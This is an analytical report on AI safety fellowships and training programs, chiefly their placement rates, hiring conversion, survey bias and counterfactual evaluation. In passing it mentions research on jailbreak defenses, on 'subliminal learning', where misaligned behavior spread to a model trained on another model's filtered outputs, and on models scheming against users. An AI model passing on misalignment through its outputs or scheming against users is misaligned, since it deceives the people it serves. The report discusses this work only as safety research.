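The table lists each result with the group it describes. The times since the program are approximate where a study covers several cohorts.

| Program and study | Group counted | Time since the program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 website | Alumni; the program has had 631 participants | Mixed, including recent graduates | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency or security |
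| MATS, summer 2026 notice | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | About a year or more | 80% work directly in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded active AI safety startups |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 106 respondents | From a few weeks to two years | 46% received later funding; employment figures unusable |
| MATS, extension follow-up | 18 of 36 participants | Five months after the extension | 61% work full-time on safety; 6–17% have salaried safety jobs; 33% independent; 22% doctorates; 17% without employment |
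| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 alumni | Less than one year to about two | 49% work or intern on alignment; 29% independent; 1.4% capabilities |
| ARENA, eighth round | 26 participants | Last day | 23% have a job lined up, all from offers made before the course |
| ARENA, fourth round | 33 participants | Soon after the course | 12% moved into safety roles; 73% pursuing them |
| AI Safety Camp, by Arb Research | Camp participants | Mixed | 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers |
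| Nine fellowships, by Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Mixed, including current participants | About 80% work in AI safety |

The MATS rows are the easiest to compare with each other because they at least describe the same program. The 78% from the 2024 survey and the 80% for pre-2025 alumni both count broad involvement in the field at least several months after the program. They suggest that most MATS graduates stay in the field and that this hasn't changed much. But the 80% also includes careers such as policy, so the share doing research could have fallen slightly even though the overall figure didn't.

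The gap between the 49% in the 2024 survey and the 6–17% after the extension is partly due to timing, since some people in the survey had been looking for work for two years, while the extension group had finished five months before. The extension also attracted people who wanted to continue a project, and 18 people are too few for a precise rate. Still, the comparison suggests that a period of grant-funded research or a doctorate is a common next step after MATS.

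It would be misleading to read ARENA's figures as a rise from 12% in the fourth round to 23% in the eighth. Both describe participants at about the same point, but the first counts people who moved into roles and the second counts people who arrived with offers. With about 30 people in each round, three or four unusually experienced participants could also account for the whole difference.

AI Safety Camp's 5–10% and MATS's 75–80% shouldn't be compared, because the camp is a part-time trial for many newcomers, while MATS accepts only a few percent of its applicants. In January 2026, MATS's leader, Ryan Kidd, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the median fellow was 27 and that about 15% already had doctorates. About 20% were undergraduates or had no degree, so MATS isn't only for established researchers. But its participants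 still start much closer to a research job than the camp's do, and would probably have higher placement rates even if neither program taught them anything.

MATS and AI Safety Camp also have different aims. In a reply to Arb Research, Kidd said that MATS puts more weight on speeding up the careers of people already heading into safety research than on converting newcomers. Kidd argued that training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and experienced mentors are scarce. A program with that aim will naturally report that a large share of its graduates work in the field. AI Safety Camp can succeed with a much lower rate if the few graduates who become researchers would otherwise have done something else.

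ARENA falls between the two. Many participants hope to go on to MATS, but an alumnus who does so still hasn't found a job. A fairer comparison between ARENA and MATS would count how many ARENA alumni have salaried research jobs two years later, including those who got there through MATS. Neither program has published that number.

### Who employs the graduates

MATS names 24 organizations that have hired its alumni and four academic research groups that alumni have joined, but it doesn't say how many people went to each. The list includes frontier AI companies, research nonprofits, university groups, the UK AI Security Institute, and smaller companies that work on safety, security or interpretability, such as Goodfire and Haize Labs. It also includes policy organizations, such as a center at RAND, and funders, such as Coefficient Giving.

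Clay found that most alumni in AI safety work at nonprofits, which is the only evidence on which sectors they work in. The finding covers governance programs too, so the share of technical graduates at companies may well be higher. In reply to a reader, Clay roughly estimated that 30 fellows, or 4.5%, had gone to frontier AI companies, leaving out those who were explicitly on safety teams. This is similar to the 1.4–4.1% of MATS alumni who said they worked on capabilities, but Clay's 30 could also include people who work on policy or security, for instance. Nobody has published how many graduates work on safety teams at frontier AI companies, which is probably the number most applicants would want.

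Three of the 13 alumni profiled on MATS's website work at Anthropic (Nina Panickssery, Johannes Treutlein and Dan Valentine), which suggests that it is an important employer. MATS picked these profiles to advertise the program, so they don't give a hiring rate. They are more useful as examples of how careers develop. Thomas Larsen continued his MATS work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Jay Bailey went home to Australia with funding for a project with someone he had met at MATS. He later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and MATS now lists him under Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit.

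Surveys taken at different times would have listed Larsen in research, then advocacy, then research again, and Bailey in independent research, then employment. Many graduates listed as independent researchers in one survey may therefore have jobs by the next. Graduates with jobs can also become independent researchers, since small organizations close and fixed-term posts end.

Some graduates have founded organizations that employ other graduates. Apollo Research is on MATS's list of places that have hired its alumni. An AI Safety Camp organizer who checked the LinkedIn profiles of the camp's alumni counted six at Apollo, including two of its co-founders. MATS lists other alumni startups, including Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. About 10% of older alumni are co-founders, so a few successful organizations could create jobs for a fair number of later graduates, but it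 isn't known how many jobs they have created so far.

### From one program to another, or onto the staff

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, so 13 must have done both. Clay was surprised that so many went on to another program, because all nine programs were meant to be advanced enough to lead directly to a job.

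Some people do more than one fellowship, and the order tends to differ by program. Of 84 ERA:AI fellows, 17 (20.2%) did another fellowship afterwards and 8 (9.5%) had done one before. The pattern was reversed for MATS, where 15 of 218 (6.9%) did another program afterwards and 33 (15.1%) had done one before. Pivotal was in between, with 10 of its 67 alumni (14.9%) doing another fellowship afterwards and 8 (11.9%) before. These figures are consistent with people often using ERA:AI as a step toward other programs and doing MATS later. ERA:AI may still be as hard to get into as the programs that follow it, since its acceptance rate is rumored to be 1%.

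Moves between MATS and the less advanced programs were common. Clay found that 13 people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, 7 between MATS and ARENA, and 6 between MATS and ERA:AI. These counts combine both directions, though most people presumably went to MATS second. The counts are probably too low, because people are less inclined to list a part-time or introductory program once they have a more prestigious one on their profile. Some of the 647 were also still in their fellowship when Clay collected the data, so they could not yet have started another.

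A commenter on Clay's post reported that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. In the survey at the end of the 2024 extension, a few fellows wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option. Clay thought so many repeat fellowships didn't seem very efficient, but the commenter disagreed and compared them to the several internships a student might do before graduating.

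Both views seem partly right. A second fellowship can give someone a new mentor and a better research record, particularly if the first was part-time. It can also provide income during a job search. Another reader suggested that some people return mainly for the funding and would do better with a grant. The placement data can't distinguish between these cases, and a program that counts any continued safety work as a success has little reason to try to separate them.

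Some graduates end up running the programs. Kidd was one of about five participants in MATS's original research pilot, joined its staff soon afterwards and became its chief executive in 2026. Biographies on MATS's website include that of a former baseball data analyst who changed careers in 2025 after AI Safety Camp and a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory classes on AI safety. No program has published how many graduates it employs. Such jobs count as work in AI safety under a broad definition but usually aren't research. They are also hard to get. Kidd puts the hiring rate for operations roles at MATS at about 2%, lower than the program's acceptance rate for fellows.

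## How many fellows do AI companies hire from their own fellowships?

Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows to work full-time on AI safety. It seems to be the only company that publishes what share of its safety fellows it hires. OpenAI's first safety fellows don't finish until February 2027, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers supervise newcomers through outside programs such as MATS.

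### The Anthropic fellowship since 2025

Anthropic planned the first cohort of its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in mid-March 2025. It mainly targeted mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. The company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the fellowship formalized this practice. Every fellow was supposed to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Later cohorts have lasted four months, with a possible extension.

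Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, to the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, which comes to about $67,000 over four months. The rate rises to $4,615 a week, or about $20,000 a month, for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, according to a job board's copy of Anthropic's posting. MATS pays much less but provides housing. Anthropic fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

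Fellows are paid but are not Anthropic employees. They mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, so they see little of the company's internal systems. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its staff but not for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS sponsors J-1 visas where necessary, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), so strong applicants who are ineligible for Anthropic's program for this reason may still be able to join MATS. Constellation, the Berkeley research center behind the Astra Fellowship, handles Anthropic's applications and interviews and hosts many of the fellows.

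The potential mentors for the 2026 cohorts included senior researchers such as Jan Leike and Ethan Perez. Nina Panickssery, one of the MATS alumni who joined Anthropic, was also listed.

Anthropic can benefit from a fellowship even when it doesn't hire the fellow. One fellow found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic describes that work as a key component of the safeguards on some of its deployed models. Research by other fellows on "subliminal learning" has also been influential. They had a model that favored owls generate number sequences, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to favor owls too, but only if both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behavior spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data carefully.

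The share of fellows who publish seems to have fallen. In the posting with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By autumn 2026, it reported that over 65% of all fellows since early 2025 had published work. The program isn't necessarily less productive, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and "produced papers" may be a looser test than "published work".

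Anthropic has given two figures for hiring:

- **Over 40% received a full-time offer.** This covers the cohorts before the January 2026 application deadline.
- **Over 35% joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.** This covers "past cohorts" as of the announcement that took applications until October 18, 2026.

These figures don't show that conversion fell. Some people turn down offers, and if both figures described the same fellows, one in eight declining their offers would turn 40% into 35%. The second figure also covers more cohorts, and some recent fellows may have accepted jobs but not yet started. Anthropic hasn't published a rate for any single cohort. In the first cohort, one person would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

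If the 35% applies to all of the 200 or more fellows so far, Anthropic has hired at least 70 of them. The number could be smaller, because the July 2026 cohort was probably still in progress when Anthropic calculated the rate, so the rate may not include it.

Future conversion rates may be harder to interpret as a measure of alignment hiring. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. A fellow who joins Anthropic to make training run faster would count toward the conversion rate but would not have a paid alignment research role.

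### Programs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or at Constellation, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits to use OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's 2026 rate.

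The two fellowships may have different aims, though they look alike. Anthropic looks for people who would be interested in working there full-time, and tells them that doing well may show they are a good fit. In its announcement, OpenAI describes its program as support for independent research and doesn't mention jobs at the company. OpenAI's pilot could therefore achieve its aim even if the company hires few of its first fellows in 2027.

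OpenAI's Residency is much more clearly a route to employment, but it covers AI research in general. OpenAI started it in April 2022 to replace its Scholars and Fellows programs. Residents are salaried employees who spend six months on a research team. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that OpenAI took about 30 residents a year, many from fields such as physics and neuroscience. Nearly every resident who performed well received an offer, and all who received one had accepted.

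That leaves out residents who didn't perform well, so the conversion rate for all residents could be far below 100%. In a cohort of 30, for example, the rate would be 77% if 24 did well and 23 of them got offers, but 37%, close to Anthropic's, if only 12 did well and 11 of them got offers. A later posting, reproduced by Opportunity Desk (2025), said only that OpenAI might consider some residents for full-time roles. Many of the residents it hires presumably work on making models more capable, so the Residency's conversion rate is weak evidence about the chances of finding alignment work.

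Anthropic has also opened two programs for people who are already established. The Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. The other, advertised as *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for people with doctorates or equivalent research experience in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law, who would test and improve how the company's models reason in those fields. Anthropic has not published outcomes for either program.

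| Program | Main subject | Length | Pay | Published hiring result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Mostly AI safety and security | 4 months | $3,850 a week in 2026 | Over 35% of past fellows joined, as of autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | AI safety | Almost 5 months | $3,850 a week | None; first cohort still running |
| OpenAI Residency | General AI research | 6 months | About $18,300 a month | Nearly all who performed well got offers, as of July 2025 |
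| Anthropic Residency | AI research, for senior people | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 a year, pro rata | None |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Expert reasoning by AI models | 4 months | $100,000–167,000 in total | None |

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run a safety fellowship. Its researchers take fellows through MATS, where Victoria Krakovna, for example, supervises work on AI control and on whether models scheme against their users. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), by two members of the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team, reports that many people the team advised on outside projects now work full-time in safety. Some are at Google DeepMind, and many others are at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Farquhar and Shah give no numbers, so we can't calculate a conversion rate.

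Google also funds doctoral students. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million for 148 researchers, but the fellowship supports many kinds of research and isn't a safety program.

### How a fellowship works as a job trial

A company learns far more about a person from a fellowship than from interviews. A four-month fellowship at 40 hours a week is almost 700 hours of work. Farquhar and Shah say that applicants for an ordinary job on the Google DeepMind safety team go through a résumé check, a short screening interview, about four longer interviews and, for very few, meetings to match them with a team. The company probably spends less than ten hours with each candidate.

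The extra time matters because research ability is hard to judge quickly, and applications to MATS only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings. After months of working with a fellow, a mentor knows whether they notice when a result is too good to be true, abandon failing ideas in time, and write code that colleagues can rely on. The fellow also learns about the company and may decide against working there.

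A fellowship is still an imperfect trial. Fellows who work mostly with public models can't show how well they would handle a company's internal code or its largest training runs. OpenAI's residents join a research team, so the Residency is a closer test of the job. Luck also affects results, because a good researcher can spend four months on an idea that turns out to be wrong while a weaker one takes over a project that was nearly certain to work.

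A host could make an offer as soon as the mentor has seen enough of the fellow's work, perhaps in the third month, and the fellow could then start the job without a gap. If the host waits for the final results, the fellow may need an extension or savings in the meantime. Anthropic hasn't published when it usually makes offers. According to the text reproduced by Opportunity Desk, OpenAI makes its decision at the end of the Residency.

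It is also unclear how many more interviews fellows and residents face before a full-time offer. Anthropic already puts fellowship applicants through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. OpenAI holds Residency applicants to the same standard in mathematics and programming as full-time staff, Lazarus reported. Both companies would therefore have little reason to repeat everything. But neither has said that fellows or residents can skip the normal interviews, and a different team might want to hold its own.

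A company may not have the money to hire every fellow who performs well. OpenAI's Residency posting ties jobs to "performance and business needs". If 15 of a company's 30 fellows are good enough to hire but its safety teams can afford only 12 new people, the conversion rate is 40%. If the next cohort has 60 equally good fellows and the budget stays the same, the rate falls to 20%.

Anthropic's budget doesn't seem to have tightly limited hiring so far. If Anthropic made offers to 40% of a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, it made four to six offers. A 35% conversion rate across roughly 200 fellows means about 70 hires, so hiring has grown almost as quickly as the program. This could change if the fellowship keeps growing and the safety teams don't.

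Some fellows will also turn down a job for practical reasons. Most full-time research roles at Anthropic require moving to San Francisco, while fellows can work remotely from Britain or Canada. Someone with a family in London might do excellent work as a fellow, then prefer a job at the UK AI Security Institute. That choice lowers Anthropic's conversion rate but is a good result for the fellow.

### Conversion is different from placement

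In an invented cohort of 30 fellows, 12 join the host company and nine join other safety employers. The conversion rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and the placement rate, which counts both groups, is 21 out of 30, or 70%. The remaining nine fellows may be studying, looking for work or doing something else.

Suppose another company hires three of its 30 fellows and 18 go to other safety employers. Its conversion rate is only 10%, but its placement rate is also 70%. The two programs are equally good for someone who mainly wants a job in the field, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to work at the host or worries about where safety researchers end up. In the first cohort, 57% of the people who found safety jobs work for the host, compared with 14% in the second.

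The share of Anthropic's past fellows who now have safety jobs is only partly known. Anthropic says it has also supported "many more fellows" to work full-time on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number. The share is over 70% if that means more people than Anthropic hired itself, but could be 50% if it only means "many others".

Even without those people, the 35% compares well with independent programs. It covers only full-time safety jobs at one company, while the best estimate for early MATS alumni was that a third to a half had salaried alignment work at any employer. But Anthropic's fellows may have been closer to getting a job when they started, since Anthropic designed the program for experienced technical people. The MATS estimate also comes from 2024, when the field was smaller.

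### Are they the fastest route, and where do they lead?

A lab-run fellowship is probably the fastest structured route to an alignment job for people who get in. Someone who applied to Anthropic in October 2026 could start in January, finish in May and join the staff soon afterwards, about eight months after applying. A MATS fellow who starts in the same month finishes the main program in April, but usually continues on an extension. MATS fellows can take jobs earlier, but an Anthropic fellow has spent the whole program working with a potential employer.

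Applying directly can be faster still. Farquhar and Shah say their hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months. But direct applicants often need experience that newcomers lack. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) posting requires three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, while Anthropic sets no such minimum for fellows.

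Applicants to the fellowship are much less likely than fellows to get a job at Anthropic. cleverhack repeats an estimate from a LessWrong post that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. If that is right and 35% of those accepted are later hired, only about one applicant in 180 gets a job at Anthropic through the fellowship.

Another worry is that these programs draw new researchers toward a few companies. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects, and the company favors applicants who would like to work there. Its stipend is more than twice what MATS pays. A newcomer who might have joined a small nonprofit could easily end up studying the problems that matter most to one AI developer. If many do the same, fewer people will check the companies' claims from outside or pursue ideas that the companies consider unpromising. Fellows who hope for a job offer may also hesitate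 to criticize their host, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The main counterargument is that some safety research can only be done well inside a company. Farquhar and Shah point to their access to frontier models, to details of how those models were made, and to large amounts of computing power. They also think that nobody else would have done much of their team's work. A researcher who joins them may therefore contribute more than they would at a nonprofit using public models. But Farquhar and Shah also say that many of their ideas gain little from being pursued inside a company and can be better pursued outside.

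Fellowships also help people who never join the host company. Anthropic's fellows have released tools that anyone can use, including Petri, which tests models for bad behavior, and software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Some fellows would not have entered the field without a well-paid way to leave their previous career. Hiring them increases the number of safety researchers at companies without taking anyone from nonprofits.

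There is little evidence on whether companies are hiring a growing share of new safety researchers. Clay found that most alumni in AI safety work at nonprofits, but that dataset included no lab-run fellowships. At least 70 hires in under two years would be a lot for a field in which MATS has had 631 participants altogether. Measuring the companies' share would require the number of new safety researchers hired each year and the number who went to each employer, and nobody has published those figures.

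Companies also attract experienced people. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from leading a research team at the grantmaker to helping design the character of Anthropic's models. If organizations outside the companies lose senior staff, they will have fewer people to supervise newcomers.

OpenAI's fellowship has prompted almost the opposite concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness safety teams. Paying outsiders for a few months, without access to internal systems, is a poor substitute for permanent safety staff. A program like this would neither concentrate researchers at OpenAI nor give many of them lasting jobs there.

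Better-paid posts elsewhere could make AI companies less attractive to fellows. The new MATS Residency offers salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months of independent safety research, according to cleverhack. It will take up to 30 people a year. The salary range includes the annual equivalent of Anthropic's stipend, about $200,000 at the 2026 rate, and the posts can last much longer than Anthropic's fellowship. However, the residency is meant for people who already have their own research agenda, so many newcomers would first need to do a fellowship or gain other research experience.

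## How far can placement rates be trusted?

Published placement rates are good evidence that many graduates work in AI safety, but weak evidence that the programs are the reason. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits what 17 programs publish about their results, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their figures, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs.

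### Who is counted

A placement rate for "graduates" leaves out everyone who quit. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* covers a six-month career program that began in October 2022 with 25 people, four of whom dropped out. If 15 of the remaining 21 had found relevant jobs and none of the dropouts had, the placement rate would be 71% for graduates but 60% for everyone who started. Few people are likely to leave a well-paid 12-week fellowship, so dropouts probably affect placement rates more for long or part-time courses.

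Placements also can't be added up across programs, because about a fifth of the alumni that Clay traced had done more than one fellowship.

### Who answers the survey

Suppose a program has 100 graduates, 60 answer its survey, and 48 of those have safety jobs. The program reports a placement rate of 80%. Without assumptions about the 40 who didn't answer, the survey can establish only that the true rate is between 48%, if none of them has a safety job, and 88%, if all of them do.

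If non-respondents find safety jobs half as often as respondents, which is plausible, then 40% of them, or 16 people, have such jobs, and the true rate is 64 out of 100.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates always equals the share of graduates who didn't answer, which is 40 percentage points in this example. A larger program with the same response rate would have an equally wide gap, because having more graduates reduces sampling error but provides no information about those who didn't answer.

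MATS published enough detail about its 2024 survey to do the same calculation. The survey got replies from 72 alumni, and about 85 others didn't respond. Of those who replied, 56 were doing alignment work of some kind, and 35 of the 56 were working or interning.

| Group and outcome | Reported rate | Lowest possible | If non-respondents do half as well | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented program, safety jobs | 80% | 48% | 64% | 88% |
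| MATS 2024 survey, any alignment work | 78% | 36% | 57% | 90% |
| MATS 2024 survey, working or interning | 49% | 22% | 35% | 76% |

It would be strange if none of the 85 alumni who didn't respond worked in the field, and almost as strange if all of them did. But a rate of 57% across all alumni is quite believable, and it would mean that MATS's headline figure was about 20 points too high.

Non-respondents could also be doing better than respondents, since someone with a demanding job at an AI company may ignore a survey from an old fellowship. The more common worry is that people who have left the field, or are still looking for work, don't want to report it. MATS describes the sample in its 2025 survey as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. If 28% of alumni answered, as the total number of fellows suggests, the range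 of possible placement rates would be 72 points wide, because the other alumni's outcomes are unknown.

Programs can narrow the range by looking up the graduates who don't answer, since many researchers have a public profile. MATS told a reader in 2024 that it was separately researching where every alumnus worked, and the 80% it later advertised may come from that research. Looking people up misses those who don't list the program, but it doesn't depend on them filling in a form.

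### Who reports the result

Programs publish placement rates partly to attract applicants and donors. LASR Labs claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship's figure of 70% appeared only in a donation appeal, though Talos did give the counts behind it (58 of 83 people). MATS and ARENA have published longer reports, which give lower figures and discuss their limitations.

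BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of an impactful role, the number of graduates, or the method behind the figure. The figure might be accurate, but an applicant can't learn much from it about their chance of getting a research job.

Thomas-Walters also found that some programs give different job-offer and placement figures on different pages, and attributes this to outdated numbers staying online. Staff who believe in a program may also settle many small questions in its favor, such as whether a policy job counts or which month to measure. This is a more likely problem than fabrication, of which there is no sign.

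An outside evaluator helps with this, but few programs have used one. AI Safety Camp is the only program in the audit that commissioned an external assessment and published all of it. Kidd, replying to the audit, suggested that the camp did so because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programs had little reason to. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. These investigations may be excellent, but applicants and other donors can't check them. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that gives a response rate and tries to estimate results for people who hadn't replied.

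### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfectly measured placement rate doesn't show how much a program helped, because some graduates would have found safety jobs without it. If 80% of graduates find safety jobs and 50% would have done so anyway, the program raised the rate by 30 percentage points.

A program with a much lower placement rate can have a larger effect. If 40% of its graduates find safety jobs but only 5% would have done so without it, its effect is 35 percentage points. Programs that introduce newcomers to the field may fit this pattern, while those that choose experienced researchers may have higher placement rates but smaller effects.

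Selection makes the 50% hard to estimate. Programs choose people with research experience, technical skill and good references, and employers look for the same things. The obvious comparison is with rejected applicants, but they were weaker candidates on average. Suppose 20% of all rejected applicants find safety jobs. The gap between them and the graduates is 60 points, twice the program's real effect:

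80 − 20 = (80 − 50) + (50 − 20)

The 30 points in the first bracket are the program's effect, and the 30 in the second are the head start that the chosen applicants already had. Real data include only the 80 and the 20, which aren't enough to work out how the 60 points divide.

Thomas-Walters suspects that much of MATS's placement rate is a head start of this kind, and points out that 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey would have joined without a stipend. People that motivated would probably have looked hard for another way into the field. The survey result is suggestive, but motivation alone doesn't get someone a mentor or a job, and a person might be willing to work unpaid because they expect the program to help them a great deal.

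Kidd replies that applicants who could already get a job at an organization such as Redwood Research or METR would presumably take it, because a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige. That is a fair point about people who join MATS without an offer. But six people who did ARENA's eighth round already had job offers, so people don't always treat training as second best to a job.

If a program speeds up careers, as MATS aims to, its effect on placement may shrink with time. For example, 80% of fellows might have jobs a year after the program, when only 50% would have had one without it. After three years, the figures might be 85% and 80%. The effect would have fallen from 30 percentage points to 5, but many fellows would have gained a year or more of work in the field. A single placement rate doesn't show how large the effect was at first or how much it later shrank.

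### How people have estimated the effect

Most programs that discuss their counterfactual effect rely on asking participants. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. (This is a different 78% from the share doing alignment work.) Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use. If half of these people chose "possibly" and meant a 25% chance, and the other half chose "probably" and meant 75%, MATS would have been responsible for the publications of about 39% of respondents. On speed, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months.

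Only 8% of the alumni who had got past a first interview thought MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. But contributing to a job offer is a much lower standard than being necessary for one.

Rocket and colleagues more usefully asked fellows what they would have done that winter without MATS. But fellows could choose several answers, so the share who expected to do alignment research alone can't be added to the share who expected to do it with another mentor. The answers also cover only that winter, and someone who would have spent it at a technology company could still have moved into safety research a year later.

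Participants can't know what would have happened without the program. They may credit it out of gratitude, or credit themselves because they like to think they would have succeeded anyway. A few MATS alumni described harm. One felt they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said MATS had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement. A placement rate includes any such losses but doesn't show them separately.

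Staff can add their own judgment to what participants report. Impact Academy rated each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the program, then multiplied the change by the program's estimated share of the credit. In its example, a fellow rises from 2 to 10 and the program claims 10% of the change, so the score is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The method is transparent and stops a program from claiming full credit for a successful career. But the score depends directly on a guess about the program's share, and a guess of 50% would have made it five times as high.

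*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes surveys that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. They covered people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. In 2023, 329 people each named the four biggest influences on their career, without a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, and six people (2%) named MATS.

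An open question like this is less leading than asking MATS alumni about MATS. But almost everyone in the survey had already entered the field or seemed likely to. If 1,000 people had attended a workshop and 990 had lost interest, the ten who stayed could still name it as a major influence, and the survey would miss the rest. So the survey can't be used to estimate a program's effect per participant. The 2% figure also doesn't show that MATS was ineffective, because MATS was young in 2023 and had few alumni who could have named it.

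One of Bergal's colleagues thought they would probably have entered AI governance eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much faster. If they were asked only whether they would have entered the field without that support, their answer would show no effect.

Arb Research evaluated AI Safety Camp in several ways and got very different results. It followed the careers of 101 participants from three online camps and found that 21 (20.8%) first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, excluding camp projects. Of these, eight (7.9% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal. But only about a tenth of all participants replied, and if the camp was pivotal for none of the others, the share falls to 1.6%.

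Arb Research preferred the 7.9% figure and based its range of 5–10% (70% confidence) on it. The range is an estimate of the share of participants who became researchers *because of* the camp, so it is far below a placement rate. In the same survey, 17 of the 24 respondents were working on AI safety or had side projects in it.

Looking up participants' careers avoids most non-response, but comparing people before and after a camp doesn't show what they would have done without it. As Arb Research acknowledges, people who join the camp are already interested in AI safety, and some would have started publishing anyway. Excluding everyone with research experience reduces the risk of crediting the camp with work they would have done regardless, but assumes that the camp made no difference to any of them.

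### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

A program could learn much more by comparing the last people it accepted with the first people it rejected. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. In a common version of this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot outcomes against application scores and look for a sudden jump at the cutoff.

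Thomas-Walters proposes measuring whether each applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. Programs already hold the applicants' scores, and most of the outcomes are visible online, so the study could use past cohorts without a survey or any change to admissions. Programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way.

The approach works only if scores near the cutoff are poor predictors of ability, and there is good reason to think they are. MATS's application data explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who turned out strongest had started "below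 average". BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* found that reviewers had rated 20% of strong participants as neutral when they applied, compared with 25% of all participants. BlueDot also looked back at a few rejected applicants and concluded that it had probably missed good people.

Small cohorts are a serious obstacle to measuring a program's effect. Suppose 14 of the 20 applicants just above a cutoff have safety jobs, compared with 10 of the 20 just below it. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50, so the program might have had no effect. With 200 people on each side and the same rates, the interval would be about 11 to 29 points. Few programs have that many applicants near the cutoff, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programs.

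MATS also has no single admissions cutoff to use for a comparison. A central score decides which applicants reach the mentors, but MATS found that mentors almost never ranked those who had only just passed that stage, so nearly everyone close to the cutoff was rejected, whichever side they were on. A useful comparison would have to look at the last offers in each stream, or at the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list who had impressed a mentor but got no initial offer. Some of those 63 may have got in after others declined their offers.

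Many rejected applicants apply to MATS again, and those who narrowly missed a place may well get into LASR Labs or Pivotal instead. If they join another program, comparing them with MATS participants measures how much better MATS is than that program. This is useful to someone with offers from both, but it would understate what all the programs achieve together.

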